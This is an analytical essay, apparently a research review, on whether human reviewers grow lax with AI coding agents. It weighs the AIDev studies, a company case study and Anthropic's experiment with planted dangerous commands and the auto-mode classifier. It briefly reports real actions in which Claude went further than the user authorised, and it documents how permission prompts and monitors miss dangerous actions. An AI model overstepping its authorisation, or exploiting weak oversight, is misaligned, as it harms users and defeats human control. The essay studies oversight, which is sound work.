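The most widely repeated figure comes from Faros AI, another company that sells engineering analytics, which measured 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high AI adoption. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that median review duration rose by 441.5%. Longer queues are a far more plausible explanation than longer reading time. If reading time had risen that much, a 20-minute review would now take an hour and 48 minutes, while developers were also merging considerably more changes.

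In *PR Review Time Is Up 441%*, a post for the software vendor Code Board, Nijat also reports that pull requests grew by 51% and that 31% more of them were merged without any review. Nijat says this happened because reviewers couldn't keep up. But if the 31% refers to the number of unreviewed merges, it may only reflect growth in total merges, and the share merged without review could even have fallen.

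No public dataset from 2026 appears to report how many minutes reviewers actively spend on each change. Without that data, a longer or shorter time to merge can't show whether reviewers are more or less careful.

### What developers report

Researchers can ask developers directly whether they read the code, although developers may overstate how careful they are. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents generated, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with it. Half found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. The respondents were volunteers, not a representative sample of developers.

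A survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev gives a higher figure. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82% said developers at their organisation still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests, so the reported manual review evidently includes a good deal of skimming. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies think their human reviewers are overwhelmed.

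Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed over 1,100 developers. It found that 48% always verified AI-generated code before committing it, and 38% said reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's.

These surveys were each run only once, so they cannot show whether the same people became less careful over time. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Both times, 88 of them rated how much AI had increased their reviewing time. The second rating was higher for 40% and lower for 23%. The average rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase. One participant recalled being more cautious six months earlier, while others described more checking. Most participants were using GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and the second survey closed before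 agents' pull requests became common, so the results provide little evidence about how people respond to today's agents.

Few organisations keep the records they would need to tell whether their own teams' reviews are getting worse. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organisation tracked defects that reached production, while 30% said it tracked developers' use of tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for.

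## Two studies of the same open-source data that disagree

Two studies followed the same people over time, so a changing mix of projects is less likely to skew their results. Both use AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests from GitHub, and both find that reviewers came to write less and approve more. They disagree about the cause. Yu and six co-authors, in *Habituation at the Gate*, attribute the change mostly to habituation to agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, saw the same change in repositories without agents and attributes it to wider trends in software development.

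### The AIDev dataset

AIDev covers 116,211 repositories, but the full collection holds only basic facts about each pull request, such as its author, description and dates. Li and colleagues collected review records only for a subset of 33,596 pull requests, which agents opened between late December 2024 and the end of July 2025 in 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. These records include 28,875 reviews and 19,450 inline comments.

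Only 24.2% of the pull requests in this subset received a formal review, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). On GitHub, a formal review can approve the change, request changes or just comment. Each reviewed pull request had about three and a half reviews on average, partly because reviewers and agents go back and forth and automated tools also submit reviews. Yu counts 16,895 of the reviews as human.

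"Reviewer" can mean different things for different agents. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. GitHub does not let people approve pull requests from their own account. A developer can therefore approve work they gave to Copilot, but needs a colleague to approve work they gave to Codex.

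### Reviewers who approved more and wrote less

Yu selected the 400 people who had reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times. They were 16% of the human reviewers but wrote 11,429 reviews, about two thirds of the total. Yu put each person's reviews in order and compared the first half with the second. Yu also divided each person's reviews into tenths and pooled everyone's first tenth, everyone's second tenth and so on.

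| | Early | Late | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% | Halves |
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenths |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenths |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenths |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and last tenths |
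| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Halves |

The paper also reports change-request rates of 11.2% and 5.6% for the two halves, but its figures for the tenths imply about 9% and 7%.

The average rise in approvals was small. About 52% of the reviewers approved more often in the second half of their reviews, 28% approved less often and 20% approved at the same rate. Individual changes varied widely (standard deviation 25 percentage points) because the typical reviewer wrote only 17 reviews, so one approval moves the rate for either half by about 12 points. Across 400 people, though, chance would almost never produce an average rise of this size.

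The approval rate rises by 14.5 points from the first tenth of a person's reviews to the last tenth, but by only 6.7 points from the first half to the second, mainly because the tenths are further apart. The midpoints of the two halves are separated by half of the person's reviews, while the midpoints of the first and last tenths are separated by nine tenths of them. If approval rises steadily, the gap between the tenths should therefore be 1.8 times the gap between the halves, or about 12 points. The remaining two or three points could be chance, since each tenth contains only about 1,100 reviews. Averaging the first five tenths and the last five gives 29.3% and 36.7%, close to the figures for the halves, so both calculations describe the same rise.

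Both also give the busiest reviewers the most weight. About three quarters of the reviews came from the 173 reviewers who wrote at least 20. When every reviewer counts equally, the rise between the halves is 6.1 points.

### Differences between agents, and a comparison with human code

Most of the evidence comes from people reviewing Copilot's changes. This table includes reviewers with at least five reviews of the agent in question:

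| Agent | Reviewers | Early approval rate | Change in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only Copilot's rise is clearly different from zero, but the agents' intervals overlap, so this isn't evidence that people relax more with Copilot than with other agents. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) also points out that comparisons of agents in AIDev mix the effects of the model, the tool and the people who use it.

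Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex (9.4 points), Copilot (9.8) and Devin (8.7), while the few results for Cursor showed a fall. Yu takes the similarity as a sign that the reviewers changed, since one agent's improvement would not affect approval of the others. But Yu notes that all four agents received updates during 2025, and if they all improved, approval would have risen for all of them even if the reviewers had not changed.

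Yu collected 11,415 reviews of 6,618 human-written pull requests from the same repositories to check whether reviewers had become more lenient overall. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than human ones (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, the approval rate for human changes had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' changes was about 10 points above that. The agents' approval rate had therefore risen about 17 points relative to the human rate.

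Half of that gain came from the fall in approvals of human code, which habituation to agents does not explain. Developers may have given the easier tasks to agents, so the remaining human changes were harder and needed more discussion. In that case the comparison exaggerates any leniency towards agents, because using agents also lowered approvals of human code. The mix of agents also changed during these months, since Copilot's agent and Codex launched in May 2025. Finally, the comparison uses monthly averages for a changing group of people. Only 26 reviewers had reviewed enough agent code in both periods for Yu to follow them individually.

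### Developers with and without agents

Awan studied 669 developers in 103 AIDev repositories before and after agents arrived, using eleven measures of how they wrote, tested and reviewed code. For comparison, Awan also followed 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group of interest. Here is an example with invented approval rates:

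| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers whose projects adopted agents | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Developers in projects without agents | 55% | 63% | +8 points |

Approvals rose by 10 points in the group with agents and by 8 points in the group without them, so the estimated effect of agents is 10 − 8 = 2 points. A simple before-and-after comparison of the first group alone would give an estimate of 10 points. The first group started 5 points lower, but that doesn't affect the 2-point estimate because a permanent difference between the groups cancels out.

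The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without agents, approvals in the first group would also have risen by 8 points. Nobody can observe this, but researchers can check whether the groups were already moving apart before adoption. Even if they were not, something else may have changed at the same time. For example, a project might write stricter rules for contributors in the month it starts using an agent. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) notes that difference-in-differences removes fixed differences between projects but may not remove the effects of engineering practices that go along with adopting agents. Some studies reduce the problem by comparing similar projects, as Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) did in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, their study of how agents affect software development.

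The largest effect Awan attributes to agents is a 76.8% increase in the length of pull request descriptions. Agents can write these descriptions themselves, so the extra text may not mean that developers made more effort. Testing improved slightly, and coding effort stayed stable. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but this also happened in the comparison group, so Awan concludes that the apparent decline in thoroughness has little to do with agents.

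How strongly this counts against habituation depends on how small an effect the study could have detected. If the developers' approval rates varied as much over time as those of Yu's reviewers, the comparison of 669 people with 228 would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. It would probably detect an effect of 6 points, about the size of Yu's, but would usually miss one of 3 points. The true margin of error is probably wider, because developers in the same repository influence one another.

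Some of the comparison group may also have been reviewing AI-written code that carried no trace of an agent. If half the comparison group did so and responded as the first group did, a true effect of 6 points would appear as 3. The wider trends Awan describes could therefore include growing trust in AI, as well as heavier workloads and wider use of AI review tools. The method removes whatever the two groups have in common without identifying it.

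### Habituation or justified trust

Yu considers three explanations for the rise in approvals: reviewers learned from experience that the agents deserved more trust, a growing backlog pushed them towards approval, or they approved by reflex after many good experiences. Yu favours the third, combined with a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers also commented less. Yu argues that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more changes but inspect each one as closely as before.

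That argument doesn't work, because a reviewer who correctly believes that errors have become rarer should also spend less time looking for them, as Lijo's model shows. Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, however closely they read it, so both explanations predict more approvals and fewer comments.

Yu also relies on a strong negative correlation (−0.556) between changes in reviewers' approval rates and changes in how many comments they wrote. At least part of this correlation is probably mechanical, because reviewers usually have less to say when they approve code than when they ask for changes.

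Yu does not report how many comments approvals carried, so the effect of the rising share of approvals can only be estimated. If approvals never carried comments, the 72.1% of reviews in the first tenth that did not approve the change must have averaged 1.40 comments each to produce the overall average of 1.01. In the last tenth, only 57.6% of reviews did not approve. If they still averaged 1.40 comments, the overall average would have dropped to 0.81, close to the 0.79 that Yu found. If approvals carried an average of half a comment each, the same calculation gives 0.91, which accounts for just under half of the fall.

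In the paper, reviewers whose approval rate stayed within 5 percentage points of where it started wrote slightly more comments later on, while those whose rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer per review. The drop in comments is therefore weak evidence of any change beyond the rise in approvals.

The rise in approvals is ambiguous because Yu's approval rate is a share of reviews, not of pull requests. A reviewer who comments twice on a change and then approves it has an approval rate of 33%, even though they approved the only change they saw. There were about 2.3 other reviews per approval in the first halves and about 1.7 in the second. Reviewers may have approved changes they would once have rejected, or they may have approved the same changes after fewer rounds of comments. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, described earlier, found no significant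 change in merge rates as projects gained experience with agents, which fits the second possibility better.

Fewer rounds could also mean that reviewers had learned to use the agent. Someone who assigns tasks to Copilot and reviews the results learns which tasks it handles well and how to describe them, so the code they receive improves even if the agent does not. Yu also fitted a statistical model for each reviewer that predicted approval from the number of reviews so far and the date. The number of reviews was the better predictor, which Yu takes as evidence against a general change over time. But growing skill at using agents would also follow the number of reviews more closely than the date. The number of reviews and the date also rise together for any one person, so a model based on 17 reviews can hardly separate them.

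Reviewers may also have begun to record approvals they used to skip. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' changes merged without human review was falling, and they present Yu's results as the opposite of their own. The two findings are compatible because Yu's data leave out changes that nobody reviewed. Suppose a developer used to merge an agent's simple changes without a review and now looks at them briefly and clicks "approve". Their approval rate rises and their comments per review fall, although they are checking more than before. Yu found that the typical size of agents' pull requests stayed the same, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because simple changes can be long.

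The longer delay before reviews doesn't settle the matter either. Yu suggests that changes waited longer and that reviewers spent less time reading them, but the recorded delay combines waiting and reading time.

Data on whether the code improved would make all of these explanations easier to judge, but neither study has any. Yu acknowledges that if the code did improve, the rise in approvals could be rational. The improvement would not have needed to be large, because the share of reviews that withheld approval fell by only about a tenth, from 69.9% to 63.2%.

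Other researchers have followed agents' code after merging, but their results depend heavily on the method. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that functions and classes that developers later removed had lasted a median of 3 days if an agent added them and 34 days if a person did. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) followed lines of code in 215 AIDev repositories and found that agents' code appeared to last longer than human code, to need changing sooner, or to be no different, depending on how the researchers set up the comparison. Few of the differences remained significant once the researchers calculated the uncertainty for each repository. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked bug fixes and other later repairs in 182 repositories. To test for habituation, a study would have to link such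 repairs to the person who approved the original change and to how many agents' changes that person had already reviewed.

### No decline in what the comments said

If reviewers were approving by reflex, their remaining comments might become vague or repetitive. Yu, Liu and Zhang looked for this in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), using 10,104 inline comments by the same reviewers. They measured how varied and how unpredictable the words were, how often comments mentioned specific pieces of code, and whether each comment contained a question, an instruction or some code.

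None of the four measures declined significantly. Comments averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth of people's reviews and 17.5 in the last. The share that contained a question, an instruction or code was 73% at the start and 71% at the end. On each measure, about as many reviewers' scores rose as fell. The results were similar without the shortest comments, whose wording is harder to measure.

This is some evidence against mindless reviewing, but it cannot show that reviewers checked the code as thoroughly as before. A reviewer who reads half as much code may write half as many comments, each as specific as usual. The measures are also crude, since half of the comments had 11 words or fewer.

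Yu, Liu and Zhang did find that individual reviewers' comments changed over time. They used a language model to represent the meaning of each comment as a list of numbers, and a person's early and late comments were further apart than two random halves of the same person's comments. They recommend using this distance to monitor habituation. But comments written around the same time often concern the same feature or even the same pull request, so early and late comments would differ simply because the project had moved on. A classifier that used such distances to tell whether comments came from the later part of someone's reviews scored 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.71 for always answering "late".

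The researchers also found that changes in the approval rate came before changes in how often comments mentioned specific code. They had thought that careless language might come first and give early warning of careless approvals.

### How both findings could be right

Yu and Awan started from different points, followed different people and compared them with different groups:

| | Yu | Awan |
|---|---|---|
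| People studied | 400 frequent reviewers of agents' changes | 669 developers whose projects adopted agents |
| Starting point | Their first reviews of agents' changes | Their work before agents arrived |
| Compared with | Human changes in the same repositories | 228 developers in repositories without agents |
| Approvals | Rose for agents, fell for humans | Rose in both groups |
| Comments | Fewer on agents' changes | Less detailed in both groups |
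| Speed of review | Slower | Faster in both groups |

The two studies may disagree about speed because they start at different points. Suppose developers used to take 20 hours to review a colleague's change, looked at their first few agent changes after about 4 hours because agents were new and interesting, and later took about 13. A study that begins with the first agent changes would find that reviews became much slower, while one that begins before agents arrived would find that they became faster. The 20-hour figure is invented, but Agarwal and colleagues did find that projects merged agents' changes several times faster than human ones. The two studies may also have timed different things. Yu's measure runs from the opening of the pull request even for a second or third review, so it includes the time an agent spends on revisions. Neither difference explains why reviews also became faster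 in projects without agents.

The comparison groups matter more for the question of habituation. Yu's human-written changes came from projects where agents may have taken over the easier work, which would make reviewers look more lenient towards agents than they were. Awan's comparison group avoids that problem because its own repositories had no agents, but it may include people who were also reviewing unlabelled AI code, which would hide a real effect. Awan's design is better for finding out whether adopting agents changed how developers review in general, while Yu's comes closer to testing whether people become more lenient towards agents' code the more of it they review.

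Differences between the samples could explain the rest. Each of Yu's reviewers had reviewed agents' code at least ten times, whereas some of Awan's developers may have reviewed very little of it. Before adoption, Awan's developers reviewed only colleagues' code, and afterwards they presumably reviewed both kinds. If a fifth of their later reviews were of agents' code, and their approval rate rose by 6 points on those reviews alone, their overall approval rate would rise by only 1.2 points. Awan's comparison would almost certainly not detect a change that small.

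## One company over 28 months of AI adoption

Public repositories show little of what happens inside companies, where managers can set output targets and decide which changes need a human reviewer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. People reviewed a shrinking share of the code and commented on less of it, but developers did not undo changes more often.

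### A target of twice as many pull requests

The company sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed them a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting how much anyone used them. Developers mostly used Cursor at first and Claude Code after the announcement. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. He et al. chose the company because conditions there were close to ideal for AI adoption, so its reviewers probably faced more new code than reviewers at most companies.

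The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI. The researchers could not see how it decides which ones to label. The label was rare before June 2025 but appeared on about 90% of pull requests by the end of the 28 months.

Automated accounts wrote about 38% of the recorded reviews, so the researchers had to separate them from human reviews. They looked for bot-like usernames and email addresses, machine-generated branch names and repetitive text, and checked borderline cases by hand. They also counted templated messages from human accounts as automated.

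### Reviewers could not keep up

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025 to April 2026, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
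| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments per month throughout, but approved about twice as many changes without comment as before. Together, reviewers commented on more changes than before. If the "before" figures also hold for early 2025, people commented on 39 of every 100 pull requests at that time and left 11 unreviewed. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every earlier 100, and people commented on about 65 of the 310 and left about 99 unreviewed. The median pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

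Late in the period, the company adopted a policy of sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so a missing human review doesn't necessarily mean a reviewer was careless.

Judging by waiting times, reviewers appear to have been overloaded before coverage fell. During 2025, the 90th-percentile time to finish a pull request rose to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests that received a human comment, it rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall time fell because fewer changes went through careful human review.

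Reviewers did not treat AI-labelled pull requests more leniently than others. He et al. compared labelled and unlabelled pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, the labelled ones were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to decision. This counts against the idea that reviewers relaxed because they trusted AI code in particular. But they may have come to trust all code more, and some unlabelled pull requests may have been partly AI-written.

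### What reverts and later fixes can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. For a typical developer, He and colleagues estimate that reverts grew 1.4-fold with AI use, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold.

When output is growing, the share of a month's pull requests that are reverts understates the share of changes that are later reverted, because the monthly total has grown since the original changes were made. Pull requests increased by roughly 9% a month on average, so if reverts typically came three months after the original change, the measured share would be about a fifth too low. If they came within a few days, the difference would be negligible. The number of reverts must also have risen considerably, since their share fell only slightly while the number of pull requests tripled.

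AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which means developers used AI, or the AI label, less often when undoing a change than when making other changes. The figure doesn't measure how often they undid changes that AI had written, so it isn't evidence of the code's quality.

Most defects probably never lead to a revert. Microsoft's .NET team found that 3 of 535 merged pull requests from Copilot's agent (0.6%) in its main repository were later reverted between May 2025 and March 2026, compared with 33 of 4,251 from everyone else (0.8%). With only three reverts, the agent's true rate could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 1.6%. By comparison, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests in open-source projects needed a fix within 30 days.

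He and colleagues also checked whether the author of a merged change opened a bug fix in the same repository within 7 or 14 days. Within 7 days, this happened after 45.5% of changes, mainly because these developers open so many pull requests that an unrelated fix often follows. To allow for busier authors, the researchers also counted new features that followed. AI-labelled changes were followed more often by fixes (by 5.3 points), but also by features (by 4.8 points). After further adjustment, these two increases differed by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.78).

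That result is too imprecise to rule out a meaningful problem. The p-value implies a margin of error of about 2 fixes per 100 changes either way, and 2 extra would be a lot if the normal number is around 4 or 5. The test also leaves out fixes by colleagues. Most importantly, it compares AI-labelled changes with other changes, not later changes with earlier ones. If reviewers became less careful with both kinds, more defects could get through review without widening the gap between them.

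One measure did get worse, as bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. Developers may have been fixing old bugs they had never had time for or new ones that AI had introduced, and the company's records don't show which. AI tools also write more standardised titles, which makes fixes easier to identify, but among changes with titles clear enough to classify, fixes were still more common in the AI-labelled ones.

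### Four explanations

The agents may have improved enough to offset the thinner review, and the improvement need not have been large. Suppose that defects are spread evenly across changes, and that reviewers catch every defect in the changes they comment on and none in the rest. The share of defects missed would then have risen from 61% to 79%, and a fall in the agents' error rate from 10% to 7.7% would have kept the escape rate level. But reviewers comment more on faulty changes, so losing those comments could let through more defects than this calculation suggests. The company's records do not show how many defects the agents' code contained before review, so they cannot be used to test this explanation.

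Alternatively, AI reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer caught. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects that each contained a known bug. Human reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before the merge, and developers discovered the rest later. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before the company's data end, found 59% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 36% of those they had missed.

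Whether replacing people with such a reviewer lets more bugs through therefore depends on how good the people were:

| Share of bugs that human reviewers catch | Share that Opus 4.6 would catch instead |
|---|---|
| 30% | 43% |
| 47% | 47% |
| 70% | 52% |

An AI reviewer could therefore replace hurried human review with no loss, but not careful review. The benchmark is split evenly between caught and missed bugs because of how Yang and colleagues selected them, so the split does not show which row describes a typical team. Newer models also did up to 25.5% worse on private code from a large company. Fewer of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, but that explained only about a fifth of the gap. The study by He and colleagues does not report what AI reviewers found at the company it examined or whether developers acted on the findings. AI review had also overtaken human review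 months before Opus 4.6 came out.

A third possibility is that the lost human review had never caught much. The 2013 Microsoft study found that most review comments concern something other than defects. More recent support comes from *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that approves and merges low-risk changes automatically. Meta built it after developers began submitting 51% more changes each, mostly because of AI agents, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. The system has merged over 331,000 changes. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the rate of production incidents (failures affecting the live service). Experts who examined the incidents apparently concluded that human reviewers would not have caught any of them, though the paper's wording is ambiguous.

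The low incident rate mostly shows that Meta can identify safe changes. Adams and colleagues give an example in which Meta's risk score flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The unflagged changes would cause incidents less than a thirteenth as often as the flagged ones, whoever reviewed them. The system also applies several other checks. Meta's results therefore support dropping human review for carefully chosen changes, but He and colleagues do not show whether their company chose as carefully.

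Finally, the defects may not have surfaced yet. The search for later fixes ended after two weeks, and many of the AI-labelled changes were only a few months old when the data ended. Serious bugs can stay hidden longer. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a bug that Microsoft released in July 2026 and that went unnoticed for over three months, until it took down Outlook and Teams in November. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, so the case shows only how long a defect can take to appear.

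The company's data cannot rule out any of the four explanations, and several may be true at once. The data do make it unlikely that thinner review quickly let through many defects serious enough that developers had to undo the changes. He and colleagues similarly conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

### Evidence that quality fell elsewhere

The figures in Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) suggest the opposite. As teams moved from low to high AI use, bugs per developer rose by 54% and merged pull requests per developer by 16%, so bugs per merged pull request rose by about a third. Production incidents per pull request more than tripled. Bugs and incidents are more direct measures of harm than reverts, and they rose alongside the 31% increase in unreviewed merges described earlier.

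But the company compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use, so anything else that changed in between could have affected the results. It also reported only measures that were significantly correlated with AI use, which would leave out any quality measure that stayed flat, as the revert rate did in the study by He and colleagues. The figures also don't show whether the bugs came from unreviewed changes.

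Press accounts of outages are even weaker evidence. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. An organisation that merges thousands of AI-written changes could easily have one such outage even if its code were safer than before. To show that review had got worse, a survey would need to relate outages to the number of changes and how people reviewed them.

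### Workload and reliability rose together

Heavier workloads could explain the thinner review at the company even if nobody trusted the agents more. A backlog makes each minute of a reviewer's time more valuable. If a minute becomes worth twice as much, the break-even error rate in Lijo's example rises from 0.85% to about 1.7%. Reviewers should then check each change less, even if they think the agent makes errors as often as before.

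Several findings fit this explanation. Queues lengthened before human coverage fell, reviewers kept commenting on about the same number of changes each month, and AI-labelled changes received as much human attention as others. Better code could also have produced that steady number, but only if the share of changes that deserved a comment happened to fall about as fast as the workload rose.

Developers elsewhere describe the same pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, reports that the extra load can cause fatigue and lead people to review superficially or not at all. Developers who used AI review tools found it no easier to keep up. Such tools may add work. After open-source projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull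 requests and 14% more comments on each one, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026).

He and colleagues cannot separate the effects of workload and agent reliability on review, because both probably increased over the same months. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 between September 2025 and February 2026. From July 2025 to April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The records do not show which model wrote each change, so they cannot be used to compare how people reviewed code from weaker and stronger models.

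The researchers tried to separate the effect of new models on output from that of growing use. Their estimates made little sense. Output appeared to fall by 12% after the first release and by a further 19% after the second, then to jump by 85% after the third. When they ran the same test for August 2025, when no model came out, they found an apparent fall of 21%. The estimates evidently included the effects of whatever else changed in those months, and the same problem would arise if the method were used to study review. Records of which model each developer used probably wouldn't solve this, because developers took up each new model gradually while also using the tools more.

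Workload and reliability may not be fully separate causes. Developers give more work to an agent that makes fewer mistakes, and the extra pull requests go to the same reviewers. More reliable agents could therefore reduce the scrutiny each change receives, even if reviewers never became complacent.

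## Approving what coding agents do

He and colleagues could not tell how many defects the company's reviewers missed, because nobody knew how many there were. Reviewers' misses are easier to measure with permission prompts, since a researcher can replace a harmless command with a dangerous one and see whether the user refuses it. Anthropic has tried this with over a thousand people, and most approved the dangerous command.

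### One dangerous command per session

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default instead, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, checks actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the testing behind the decision, including an experiment on how well people catch dangerous actions.

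A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

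Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The full breakdown follows from the counts that Anthropic published:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Asking them to check the allowed commands would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant confirmation wears people out. But he points out that auto mode still misses 11% of the commands, and he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

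### Repetition or reliability?

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were not simply harder to recognise.

This is good evidence that people become less likely to catch a dangerous command as a session goes on. It doesn't show that they are less likely to catch one when the agent is more reliable, because every tester saw exactly one dangerous command, so the experiment did not vary reliability.

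After 50 prompts, a tester could be habituated or tired from answering the same kind of question. The tester had also seen the agent propose 50 harmless commands in a row, which is a reason to trust it. Repetition and evidence of reliability increased together with each prompt, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

These two possibilities would have different consequences as agents improve. Suppose each session contains 100 prompts. One agent proposes a dangerous command in every session, and a better agent does so in one session out of a hundred. If attention depends on how many prompts the user has already answered in the session, users will catch the same share of both agents' dangerous commands, because a dangerous command from either agent is as likely to come at the tenth prompt as at the ninetieth. If attention depends on how long it has been since the last alarming command,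 users will catch a much smaller share of the better agent's dangerous commands, because each comes after about 10,000 harmless ones.

Research on security warnings suggests that repetition itself makes people less attentive. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study in which people habituated less to warnings that changed in appearance. Changing a warning's appearance doesn't change the risk, so trust alone can't explain the result. But the study concerns warnings in general, and users may also respond to a coding agent's track record.

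Testers may also have kept reading the prompts but become more reluctant to refuse. We can't check this because Anthropic does not report how often they refused harmless commands. Suppose they refused 3% of them early on, the rate among Claude Code users in general. If that rate fell to 0.5% later in the session, this reluctance alone would explain the whole drop from 17% to 5%, with no loss of ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If it stayed at 3%, testers late in a session hardly distinguished between the two.

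Anthropic says the dangerous command appeared "partway through" each session, but doesn't say whether the timing was random. Only testers with long sessions could see it after 50 prompts, and they may have differed from the rest. For example, they may have been quicker to approve prompts or worked in a way that produced more of them. Random timing would reduce this problem but not remove it, since short sessions would still end before the fiftieth prompt.

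Anthropic also does not say how many testers were in each group. If no other testers did better than the early group, the late group can have had at most about 300 people, because a larger one would have pulled the overall figure below 13.6%. Chance could plausibly explain the drop if the late group had 20 people, but not if it had 300.

### How far the result applies to real work

The testers had little to lose, because a command that wipes a test environment does them no harm. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who bears none of the damage from a mistake should spend no time looking for it. Developers say they take the setting into account. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 82% said they were more likely to grant a permission if the agent was working in a controlled or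 isolated environment.

Developers working on their own projects might therefore catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. They might also catch fewer, because they have often used the same agent for months and nobody is evaluating them. This objection applies less to the drop during the session than to the overall rate, because every tester worked in the same artificial setting.

Anthropic has an interest in the result. Its article promotes auto mode as well as reporting on its safety, and says that business customers who adopt it produce about 25% more pull requests. The company was more cautious in March 2026, when it published *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That article reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user authorised, and concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action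 carefully. In August, the company still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

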